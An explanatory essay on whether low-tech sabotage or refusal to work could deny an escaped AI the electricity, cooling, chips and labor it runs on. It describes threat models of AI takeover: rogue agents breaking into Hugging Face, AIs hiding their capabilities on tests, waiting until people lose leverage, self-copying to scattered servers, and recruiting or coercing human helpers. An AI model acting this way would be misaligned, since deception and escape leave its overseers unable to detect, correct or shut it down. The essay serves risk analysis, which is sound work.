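# Whether low-tech sabotage could deny AI systems electricity, cooling and chips

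## What AI computing runs on, and what counts as low-tech sabotage

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and software agents are programs, but they run on physical equipment. Their chips sit by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings that hold computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The chips need constant electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that the building has to remove. People do most of the work of running the power plants, making the chips and repairing what breaks.

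Some researchers worry that a future AI system could escape human control and take over part of this infrastructure. Opinions differ on whether people without an army could then stop it by withholding what it runs on. Much of the disagreement is about practical matters, such as how long a damaged grid stays out of service or how much a capable AI could still do with a tenth of its chips. People would be trying to take away *compute*, which usually means the computing capacity available to an AI system, counted in chips and the time they run. Infrastructure denial means withholding electricity, cooling, chips or labor from AI systems, by causing damage or refusing to work.

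### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data center demand rose 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose 3%. Demand from data centers that specialize in AI rose by half. The agency expected data centers to use about 950 TWh a year by 2030. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a newer IEA projection of roughly 1,000 TWh.

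Data centers use a larger share of electricity in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that they used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute of the electric power industry, puts the current share at 4% to 5%.

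These totals cover every kind of data center, including the ones that handle email, banking and video, so AI accounts for only part of them. All data centers together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, by the IEA's count. A general power shortage therefore might not stop an AI, because whoever allocates electricity on a damaged grid could cut off homes and factories and keep the data centers running on a few percent of the normal supply. In practice, rationing would be less precise, since the lines have to reach the right buildings and the grid has to stay stable. Some places are also far above the global average. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts data center capacity on the island of Ireland at 1.26 gigawatts, on a system with a peak demand of 7.1 gigawatts.

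### From the power plant to the chip, and out as heat

Before electricity leaves a power plant, a transformer raises its voltage, often to hundreds of thousands of volts, to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. That loss grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage, and thus a tenth of the current, cuts it to about a hundredth. Transmission lines carry the power across country to substations, where more transformers lower the voltage for local use. The biggest, called large power transformers, are custom-built, and their average lead times (the wait between order and delivery) roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

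A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI site can draw more than 100, using as much electricity in a year as about 100,000 households. The largest site under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to the IEA. Customers of that size often have a dedicated substation.

Song and colleagues describe how voltage falls in stages inside a data center, from thousands of volts where the grid meets the building to less than one volt on the chip, with the current rising at each stage. Batteries along the way can bridge a failure until backup generators start. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. Designers conventionally feed a rack at 48 volts, but at that voltage a rack drawing a full megawatt would need about 20,000 amperes, which takes an unmanageable amount of metal to carry.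 The industry is moving to 800 volts, at which the same rack needs 1,250 amperes. Newer AI sites therefore rely on power equipment that older data centers never had, and the IEA warns that some of it depends on inputs from a small number of producers, notably in China.

Computers turn the electricity they use into heat. The IEA compares the heat that a rack in an advanced AI data center will soon have to shed to the output of 30 household gas boilers. Removing that much heat with air alone is difficult, so in many AI servers a liquid runs close to the chips and carries the heat away. Chillers and cooling towers then pass it to the outside air. The pumps, fans and chillers also need electricity. For data centers that rent space to many customers, Song and colleagues use an electricity split of 56% for the computers, 22% for cooling and 22% for everything else, including losses in the power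 equipment. A site that loses its electricity therefore loses its cooling too, unless backup power also runs the cooling equipment.

Some sites are starting to generate their own power. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers don't want to keep waiting for grid connections. To be reliable, a plant independent of the grid has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves, and most developers still prefer the grid. Building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, but Song and colleagues estimate that the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Much of that time is spent on queues, permits and studies. An AI in charge of a grid might skip them, so these estimates are a poor guide to how fast power could be restored after damage.

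### From a chip design to a working server

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips in software. Most designers own no factory, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer. Taiwan's TSMC is the most important one for advanced chips. In its factories, known as fabs, machines build the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps over a few months.

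In the next step, packaging, machines cut the disc into separate chips and mount each one next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Other companies put the finished packages on circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. Technicians at the data center connect power, cooling and network cables, and test everything.

A shortage at any of these stages holds up the rest, even without sabotage. The IEA reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed within six months, and expects it to last at least through the end of 2027.

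Losing electricity and losing new chips would affect an AI on very different timescales. A server without power stops as soon as its backup runs out, and it can usually restart when the power returns. A halt in chip production doesn't affect the chips already in use, which Smith and colleagues assume stay in service for about five years. The loss of compute grows slowly as old chips retire, and it is also slow to reverse. To stop an AI within days, sabotage would therefore have to affect power, cooling or the machines themselves, since sabotaging fabs would mainly reduce how much compute the AI had some years later.

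### Training, inference and weights

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. In its basic form, a program predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error and adjusts an enormous set of numbers to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of words. The resulting numbers, called the model's weights, contain what it has learned. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or take the next step in a piece of work. An AI that has escaped control needs inference more urgently than training, because it can keep using its existing abilities without further training but cannot act at all without inference.

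Interruptions affect training and inference differently. In training, thousands of chips work in sync on the same calculation, so trouble with some can hold up all the rest. But operators regularly save the state of the run and can resume from the last save after a blackout, so a few hours without power delays training by little more than those hours. Inference stops at once in the building that lost power, though another site with the same model and spare chips can take over.

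AI servers may have a lot of spare capacity. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their maximum on average, and that inference servers will average only 20% in 2030. Inference servers run lower partly because companies keep machines ready for the busiest hours. An AI that no longer served customers could use all of that spare capacity for its own purposes, so losing half of its inference servers might reduce what it could do by much less than half.

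Weights are also easy to copy, because they are ordinary computer files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Destroying a data center would not destroy a model whose weights are also stored somewhere else. But a copy can't run until a person or program loads it onto enough AI chips with power and cooling. The debate is about compute because people could hardly hope to find and erase every copy of a file, while the machines that can run it at scale are large, hot and expensive.

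### The scenario

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes rogue AI as AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans did not intend. In a small-scale incident of this kind, AI agents escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedures.

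The scenario here goes much further. An AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down by ordinary means. Researchers call this loss of control. The AI controls some important infrastructure, perhaps including the software that runs several data centers and some of a power grid's control systems, and perhaps has money to pay people. It doesn't control everything. Some people still know that something is wrong and are free to act, though others may keep working for the AI because they need the wages or don't know who employs them.

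If the AI controlled no infrastructure, the owners could switch off its machines. If it already had robots that could run and repair everything, a refusal to work would achieve nothing, and damage would last only until the robots fixed it. The argument is limited to the period between these two situations, and nobody knows how long that period would last or whether there would be one.

### What counts as low-tech sabotage

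Low-tech sabotage is deliberate physical disruption by people without military weapons or advanced cyber tools. A strike by power plant workers does not count because the workers damage nothing, but it is still a form of infrastructure denial and could have similar effects.

Military strikes are a separate matter because they need a state, or something close to one, with missiles, drones and the intelligence to aim them. Cyber operations work through software, where a capable AI would probably be at its strongest. An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics, and producing one over a wide area requires a nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude.

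Sabotage also differs from a lawful shutdown, in which the operator turns off its own machines. Axios reports that at OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior by an agent, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that would not run without a valid authorization. Such measures would be far better than sabotage if they worked. But while a company can turn off single servers, a powerful system runs across many machines, and there is "no single plug to pull". There is a case for considering sabotage only once the operator's own measures have failed.

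Sabotaging today's infrastructure is a crime and harms the people who depend on it, including hospital patients and families who need heat.

Nobody has ever tried to deny compute to a rogue AI, so the evidence has to come from other events, and some of the best comes from wars. Armies have attacked power grids for months, and the IEA notes that data centers have become targets in conflict zones. These attacks are not low-tech, but they give a rough upper bound on what low-tech sabotage could do, because an army can usually do more damage than a small group and can do it again after each repair. If a country keeps most of its electricity through a long bombardment, it is hard to see how a few dozen people could black it out for a year. But a missile strike that closes a data center is weak evidence of what people without missiles could do.

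The bound is rough, partly because employees have access that an enemy army lacks. Armies also choose their targets for military and political ends, and may do less damage than they could. And a country at war can count on repair crews who want to restore power and on spare parts from its allies, while an AI that had turned most people against it might have neither.

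## The case that AI cannot do without the people who run its infrastructure

The more human labor an AI still needs, the more a shortage of repair crews would harm it. Some writers think it needs so much that a war against humanity would destroy the AI too. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarizes one such argument by the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, who pointed out that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Robots might one day do that work, but robots able to build and fix every machine in the world would be enormously complex, and still more robots would have to service them. Living things avoid this regress because they start from cells, which copy themselves.

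The regress is less of a barrier than it sounds, since robots could in principle repair other robots of the same kind, as doctors treat other doctors. How often robots break down and how hard they are to fix matter more, and Lee's later arguments are mostly about those two questions.

### Why killing everyone could doom the AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published an essay arguing that both sides can lose such a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone in an economy like today's would probably doom itself.

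People run the power plants and manufacture replacements for the many grid parts that break. Chips wear out within several years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge needed is unwritten. Engineers at these companies learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

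AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but thinks it couldn't be confident of success without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on untested skills. Better robots would only partly solve the problem, because even people with excellent hands take a long time to learn a trade.

AI Impacts argues that if the AI practiced before it acted, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid than that it is lying about its goals. But the practice might not look suspicious. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expects AI companies, fabs and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then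 learn these trades openly, with its owners' encouragement.

An AI might also persuade or force skilled people to keep working until it had learned what they know. According to the essay, this seems much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who are spread around the world. That is true if the workers have to be won over. But a turbine technician can do the job without knowing much about who owns the plant, and an AI that kept paying wages through existing companies might only need most people to carry on as usual.

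The last objection is that an AI might not care about its own survival. AI Impacts answers that the scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, and nearly any such goal requires it to survive. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. The essay acknowledges, however, that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do something similar.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog complained that the essay never considers these problems from the perspective of an AI that wants to solve them. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but finds it more interesting to ask how many more. As a starting point, the commenter imagines the chief financial officer of a medium-sized tech company, a position with about as much influence as people might realistically give an AI within a decade or two. The comment doesn't list what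 that officer could do to help an AI run without people, but buying spare parts years ahead and investing in repair robots seem like obvious candidates. Neither would make the AI independent, but both would lengthen the time it could last without help. The essay never estimates that time, so I think the complaint is mostly fair.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how his team looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that it would fail without four things: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the AI would be in no hurry, because people who had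 lost control would probably not get it back. An AI that depended on its workers would have a reason to keep them alive until it had replaced them, but they could remain useful to it for years without regaining control.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. The definition includes the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain it all. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to keep repairing and replacing their equipment. To grow, they might at first shrink their models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centers and power sources. In January 2026, Cotra thought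 a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

An AI could know how to do everything and still be vulnerable while it was short of robots. Suppose it could run a power plant through robots, but people still did the work. Planned Obsolescence notes that if they all died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid, though it might also find a creative way around the problem.

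A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes stages on the way to full automation. A sector reaches the stage Cotra calls adequacy when machines can produce anything at all in it without people. Farming is far from this stage, because yields would fall to zero without people, even though losing tractors and other machines would probably cut them by well over 90%. At parity, losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as it already would in chess.

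Cotra applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, power plants and everything else that AI systems run on. She thought research was already very close to adequacy. She expected production to get there later, mainly through deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Production is what matters for infrastructure denial, because an AI that can improve its own software still stops running when it loses power.

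All these definitions describe a case in which everyone leaves at once. If AI production is short of adequacy, a total walkout would eventually stop the AI, but little follows from that about what would happen if one worker in ten walked out. Cotra also warns that AI systems might take over the world and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about timing

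In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's skepticism comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots bring lunch to people at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Self-driving cars have a similar history. Lee says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

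Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots are close to good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, so people can pick up fragile things without crushing them. This is much harder for robots than dancing. He is at least as worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

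Someone also has to be on site to climb telephone poles, crawl through tight spaces to connect cables, or help a machine at a particular mine in Chile. Robots could do 99% of such a job and still need a person there for the rest. Lee expects companies to keep choosing this combination, because a specialized robot with a human helper is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid that can do everything. If he is right, AI could do a very large share of physical work and still depend on people in thousands of places.

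Lee argues that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down. He imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a specific problem.

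Cotra thinks software is the robots' main weakness, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, so better software could make many existing ones useful. She expects companies to train AI on the unwritten parts of chip production because automating them would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error, though it might do them badly at first. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate this work, but he isn't sure that replacing people would make a fab much more productive.

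Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of less profitable industries that supply parts and materials. Cotra pointed to general-purpose robotics. AI learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time by training on a broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to develop similarly. She also thinks very intelligent AI might skip humanoids and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it could take decades.

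The know-how argument looks stronger for a sudden loss of all the workers than for a gradual handover. If fabs spend years training AI alongside their engineers, the AI will learn much of the engineers' unwritten knowledge. An AI that broke with humanity before then would have to learn it while its existing chips aged.

### What robot production shows so far

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against relying on that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The current supply of precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and joints, limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year.

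They also consider what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become able to do most manual work. They think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. These estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build robots. An AI in open conflict with its workers might not have that human labor, although robots could replace some of it.

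Lee's point about repairs matters because a fleet's long-run size is roughly its yearly production multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each works for five years, the fleet will be 50 million. If each robot lasted a week and nobody could repair it, the same factories would sustain only about 190,000.

Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Lee had said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. But about 70% of the humanoids shipped went to labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centers, and the best-known deployments each cover one task in one controlled area. BMW used humanoids at a plant in South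 Carolina for 11 months before their maker retired them, which is far longer than a week but far shorter than a human career.

### How many people an AI needs

Near the end of the debate, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted. Cotra would like someone to map all of AI production, work out what people and machines each do, and track how the number of people needed changes.

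Cotra cares how many human workers an AI would need because the number affects how an AI takeover could happen. An AI that needed tens of millions would need something like the cooperation of whole countries. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. They might not need much expertise either. Cotra asks Lee about a world in which people do unskilled physical work wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also thinks it would take far more than a thousand workers, probably tens of millions, because the work is so spread out.

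A smaller workforce would be easier for an AI to pay, watch or threaten, but each worker would matter more. If an AI depended on a thousand people and fifty of them quit, it would lose 5% of its labor, while losing fifty people out of ten million would make no measurable difference. Whether a smaller workforce helps the AI depends on how easily it could replace workers who quit.

The number of people an AI needs also depends on how long it has to survive. The guess of tens of millions covers everything that keeps AI going, including mining and chip production. An AI that only had to survive the next three months could do without new chips and most of the people who make them. It would still need power, cooling and someone to fix what broke, but that takes far fewer people. Stopping an AI in a short conflict would therefore be harder than the guess suggests.

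### Whether dependence gives people leverage

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. In the model, AI systems that share the same technology can fail together, and people then help to restore them. Helping people uses up an AI's resources in normal times, but it benefits the AI in the long run if people mainly restore the AIs that have been helpful. It doesn't if people restore helpful and selfish AIs alike.

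In the model, helpful behavior disappears if people are too inaccurate in choosing which AIs to restore. It also disappears if the AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, however well people choose. Choosing well takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

Lo and Zhao model natural selection among many AIs over generations, so their results can't predict how a conflict with one rogue AI would go. The conditions still make sense in such a conflict: people would have to withhold something from that AI in particular, the AI would have to be unable to manage without it, and enough people would have to make a personal sacrifice for everyone's benefit.

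Power plant workers would find it difficult to withhold electricity from data centers alone. If they walked out, homes and hospitals would lose power too, and an AI that controlled distribution could shift most of the shortage onto those homes and hospitals. The workers would also give up their wages, and perhaps risk worse, without knowing whether anyone elsewhere was doing the same.

The workers' leverage also depends on how easily they can be replaced. Suppose a plant has 100 trained operators and can run with 60. Forty could refuse to work without stopping it, and even a larger refusal would fail if the AI could bring in replacements quickly enough. AI may therefore need tens of millions of people as a group but hardly any particular one of them. Unwritten knowledge makes workers harder to replace, because a newcomer who lacks it may take months to become useful.

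Lee has argued that an AI would find it hard to recruit people for a hostile project. In comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars trying to build factories for killer robots. It would need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and some workers would realize what they were making and report it. One reader answered that people can already earn money remotely and use it to hire others in cities they will never visit. Another pointed out that warehouse workers already follow software instructions about what to pack. Lee's argument applies better to building a secret army than to keeping an existing power plant open, because the plant already has its permits and staff, and producing electricity would not arouse suspicion.

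Sabotage by a few people could add to a wider refusal to work. How long any damage lasts depends on the people who can repair it. The AI loses a few hours or days if repair crews turn up, but if they stay away, a normally minor failure could last much longer and ordinary wear would cause new ones. If the crews opposed the saboteurs, the saboteurs would have to keep causing damage faster than the crews could repair it.

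People can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that delegating a great deal to AI could gradually reduce people's ability to decide for themselves. If AI also ran payments, deliveries and hospital systems, cutting off its power would stop those services, and people might need them back before the AI ran short of anything essential.

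## The case that sabotage would fail against a capable AI

An AI that still needed millions of workers would have a good reason not to provoke them. Many people who think sabotage would fail therefore expect a capable AI to avoid open conflict until it needed few or none of them. Others argue that copies of the AI would survive on whatever chips remained, or that it would repair the damage and find people to help it. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others were wrong.

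### Waiting until people lose their leverage

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Roman Yampolskiy imagines a hostile AI that is in no hurry because it doesn't age. It makes itself useful to energy grids, banks and hospitals, and people rely on it more every year. By the time it acts openly, they have almost no ability left to resist.

A common version of the argument requires neither decades nor superintelligence. Suppose that training an AI as capable as a skilled professional takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The amount of computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Companies would use the copies throughout the economy because doing so was profitable. If the copies were hostile, they could behave well until they had a real chance of winning together, much as a population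 may avoid small, doomed revolts until it can rise all at once. In the meantime, people could still shut down the relatively few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore have reason to secure some servers against shutdown before anyone learned of their intentions.

If an AI behaved this way, sabotage would be most likely to work while the AI still seemed harmless, when hardly anyone would see a reason to attempt it.

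Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the loss of leverage a mathematical form. In the model, people and an AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them at least as well off as they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Here x is the share of resources people need to be that well off, and θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. The loss people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, including through sabotage, is γ, also measured as a fraction of the AI's full output.

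Suppose people need 30% of the resources. While the AI would lose 50% of its output without them, they may not need to threaten any damage. Once it would lose only 10%, they would have to be able to destroy more than another 20%. That gets harder as the AI grows. Damage that reduces its output by 20% today would reduce it by only 2% after its output had grown tenfold.

Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that the harm people can do to it doesn't keep up. The second assumption could fail if the added capability came from a few enormous data centers, because losing any one of them would harm the AI more than before.

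### Why an AI might not wait

Waiting has risks for the AI too. Companies often replace their models within months, and retraining can change what a model does. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend might lose them, or lose its access to compute, before it was ready to act. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI expecting to be replaced soon may take significant risks. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw some realistic chance of success. But a small chance might be enough if the alternative was deletion. The first serious attempt could therefore come from an AI that still depended on people for almost everything. It would have other options, though, such as bargaining with its developers.

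People might also start the conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies research on the causes of war to a conflict with AI of roughly human-level power. When one side is gaining strength, the other has a reason to attack before the balance shifts, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The rising side may expect this and strike first. Either way, the conflict starts before the rising side is as strong as it wants to be.

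Goldstein also expects both sides to misjudge their chances, because nobody has fought such a war and AI abilities are hard to measure. An AI could start too early by mistake. If several AIs had different goals, one could also act early and alarm everyone, even if the others were willing to wait. Good foresight would reduce these risks, but a far-sighted AI might still conclude that waiting was too risky.

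Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after an AI escapes, when it is already capable but has not yet spread or secured backup infrastructure. It still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Denying it infrastructure would be much more promising then than later, if people recognized the situation in time.

### Recognizing the danger in time

People might not be able to tell when to act by testing an AI's abilities. In Mohseni's model, people will halt any AI they know is highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and lose little by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including the ones that mean no harm. People then learn nothing from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show that it is hostile.

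Better detection would weaken this result. Hiding benefits the AI only if what it gives up to hide is worth less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that the test misses the deception. If tests caught nine attempts in ten, the AI would have to give up less than a tenth of that value.

Even an open attack might leave people unsure who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Analysts and current and former officials played senior national security advisers to the US president. They first heard that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading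 through the world's digital systems and had begun to take control of factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Doing both would be very difficult. Some measures seemed sensible whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

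Many players in RAND's exercise wanted a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, but thought the US government had neither a plan nor the ability to carry one out. Some thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That view partly reflects how RAND wrote the scenario, since the AI agents had already spread everywhere by the time the players learned about them. The scenario also identified the culprit after a week, which might not happen in a real crisis. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how unprepared these players felt than of who would win.

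In two of the runs, some players thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people acting on their own could destroy systems essential to the response, and the players never agreed. Saboteurs outside government would have the same problem with much less information. If they mistook a foreign cyberattack for a rogue AI, they might shut down the computers defending them.

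### Copies on scattered machines

Even if people identified a rogue AI and damaged the data centers where it was running, it might survive elsewhere. Current models already run in more than one data center, as a Vox article about Michael Vermeer's work at RAND points out. A rogue AI could copy itself to every server it could reach, and stopping it might then require shutting down large parts of the internet.

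One exercise in Washington ended in defeat because a capable AI survived the shutdown, according to a participant. The scenario drew on AI 2027, a detailed story about how AI might develop and escape control. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. When the AI openly went rogue, they shut down AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players thought it would find a way to regain power. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have been able to fight it.

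They did not play out that recovery. The defeat was what they expected to happen next, so it depended on how much they believed an AI could do with a few computers. The delay of several months may have mattered as much as the AI's abilities. A shutdown within hours might have left no copy running, although stored copies could still have survived.

Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about how little hardware an AI could be left with and still recover. The first imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots would collect chips and panels from houses and data centers, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. Solar cells last about 30 years, and the commenter thought well-kept chips could last for decades, which would give the AI time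 to build a simpler, slower version of today's chip industry.

The other commenter replied that the power grid would fail within days and the AI would run out of electricity within weeks. But the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Once the commenter realized this, they agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

The story is a good reply to the claim that any AI would stop working if the grid failed. It is less relevant to a conflict with living people, who would notice robots taking chips and panels from their houses. It also assumes that a brilliant AI would fit on one chip. Power would be another constraint. A rooftop panel rated at 400 watts might average about 80 watts over a year, while a data center GPU can draw 700 watts. Running one such chip continuously would take about nine panels, plus batteries for the night. Replacing the supply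 of a 100-megawatt data center would take more than a million panels.

If people shut down the AI companies but kept ordinary data centers running, a surviving copy of the AI could try to rent servers there or break into them, so it wouldn't necessarily have to rely on scavenged equipment. The danger would depend on how much a capable AI can do with little compute, and on how much of the world's AI computing remains outside the largest sites.

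Gruetzemacher argues that people could contain an AI without finding every copy, as long as the surviving copies couldn't operate freely. But if people restored power and networks without first removing the AI, the threat could return at nearly full strength. They could avoid this by leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely or replacing the affected equipment, but either would be extremely costly. The dispersal of copies is a strong reason to doubt that sabotage could end the danger for good, but a weaker reason to think it would achieve nothing, because an AI that had lost most of its chips might be unable to do much for months.

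### Repair, relocation and human helpers

The AI would also respond to the damage. Besides diverting power from homes to its data centers, it could move work from damaged sites to intact ones and pay crews to make repairs. If saboteurs disabled two data centers a month and each took three months to repair, an average of six would be out of service at any time. An AI with 100 sites of equal size would then lose about 6% of its compute, or 2% if repairs took one month. It could also protect the remaining sites better after each attack, at some cost.

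Relocation works only while other sites have spare chips and power. Small losses might barely affect the AI, but very large ones would leave it with nowhere else to run. Repair is similarly limited by the supply of spare parts and labor.

Human helpers could supply much of the missing labor. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than a few percent of humanity but less than half choose to accept two AI systems as their government. Most simply want to be on the side of a rising power. They include employees of a robotics company, who understand the technology. With the AIs' help, this minority wins a global war. The AIs then privately build enough robots to run an economy without people before turning on the survivors. The scenario is fictional and offers no evidence that so many people would change sides, but it illustrates how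 an AI could use human labor to get through its most vulnerable period without majority support.

Workers who are easy to replace have little leverage, and Mohseni's model gives the same result for whole groups of suppliers. If the AI can buy an input from any of several similar groups, they undercut one another, however badly the AI needs it. The suppliers would have leverage only if they acted together or if one of them controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere.

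Recruiting people is also risky for the AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence could not count on persuading people, and that each attempt might expose it. Organizations can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve important actions. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defense is perfect, but they hope to slow the AI down, make its efforts harder and make it easier to detect, since physical and mathematical limits apply to it too.

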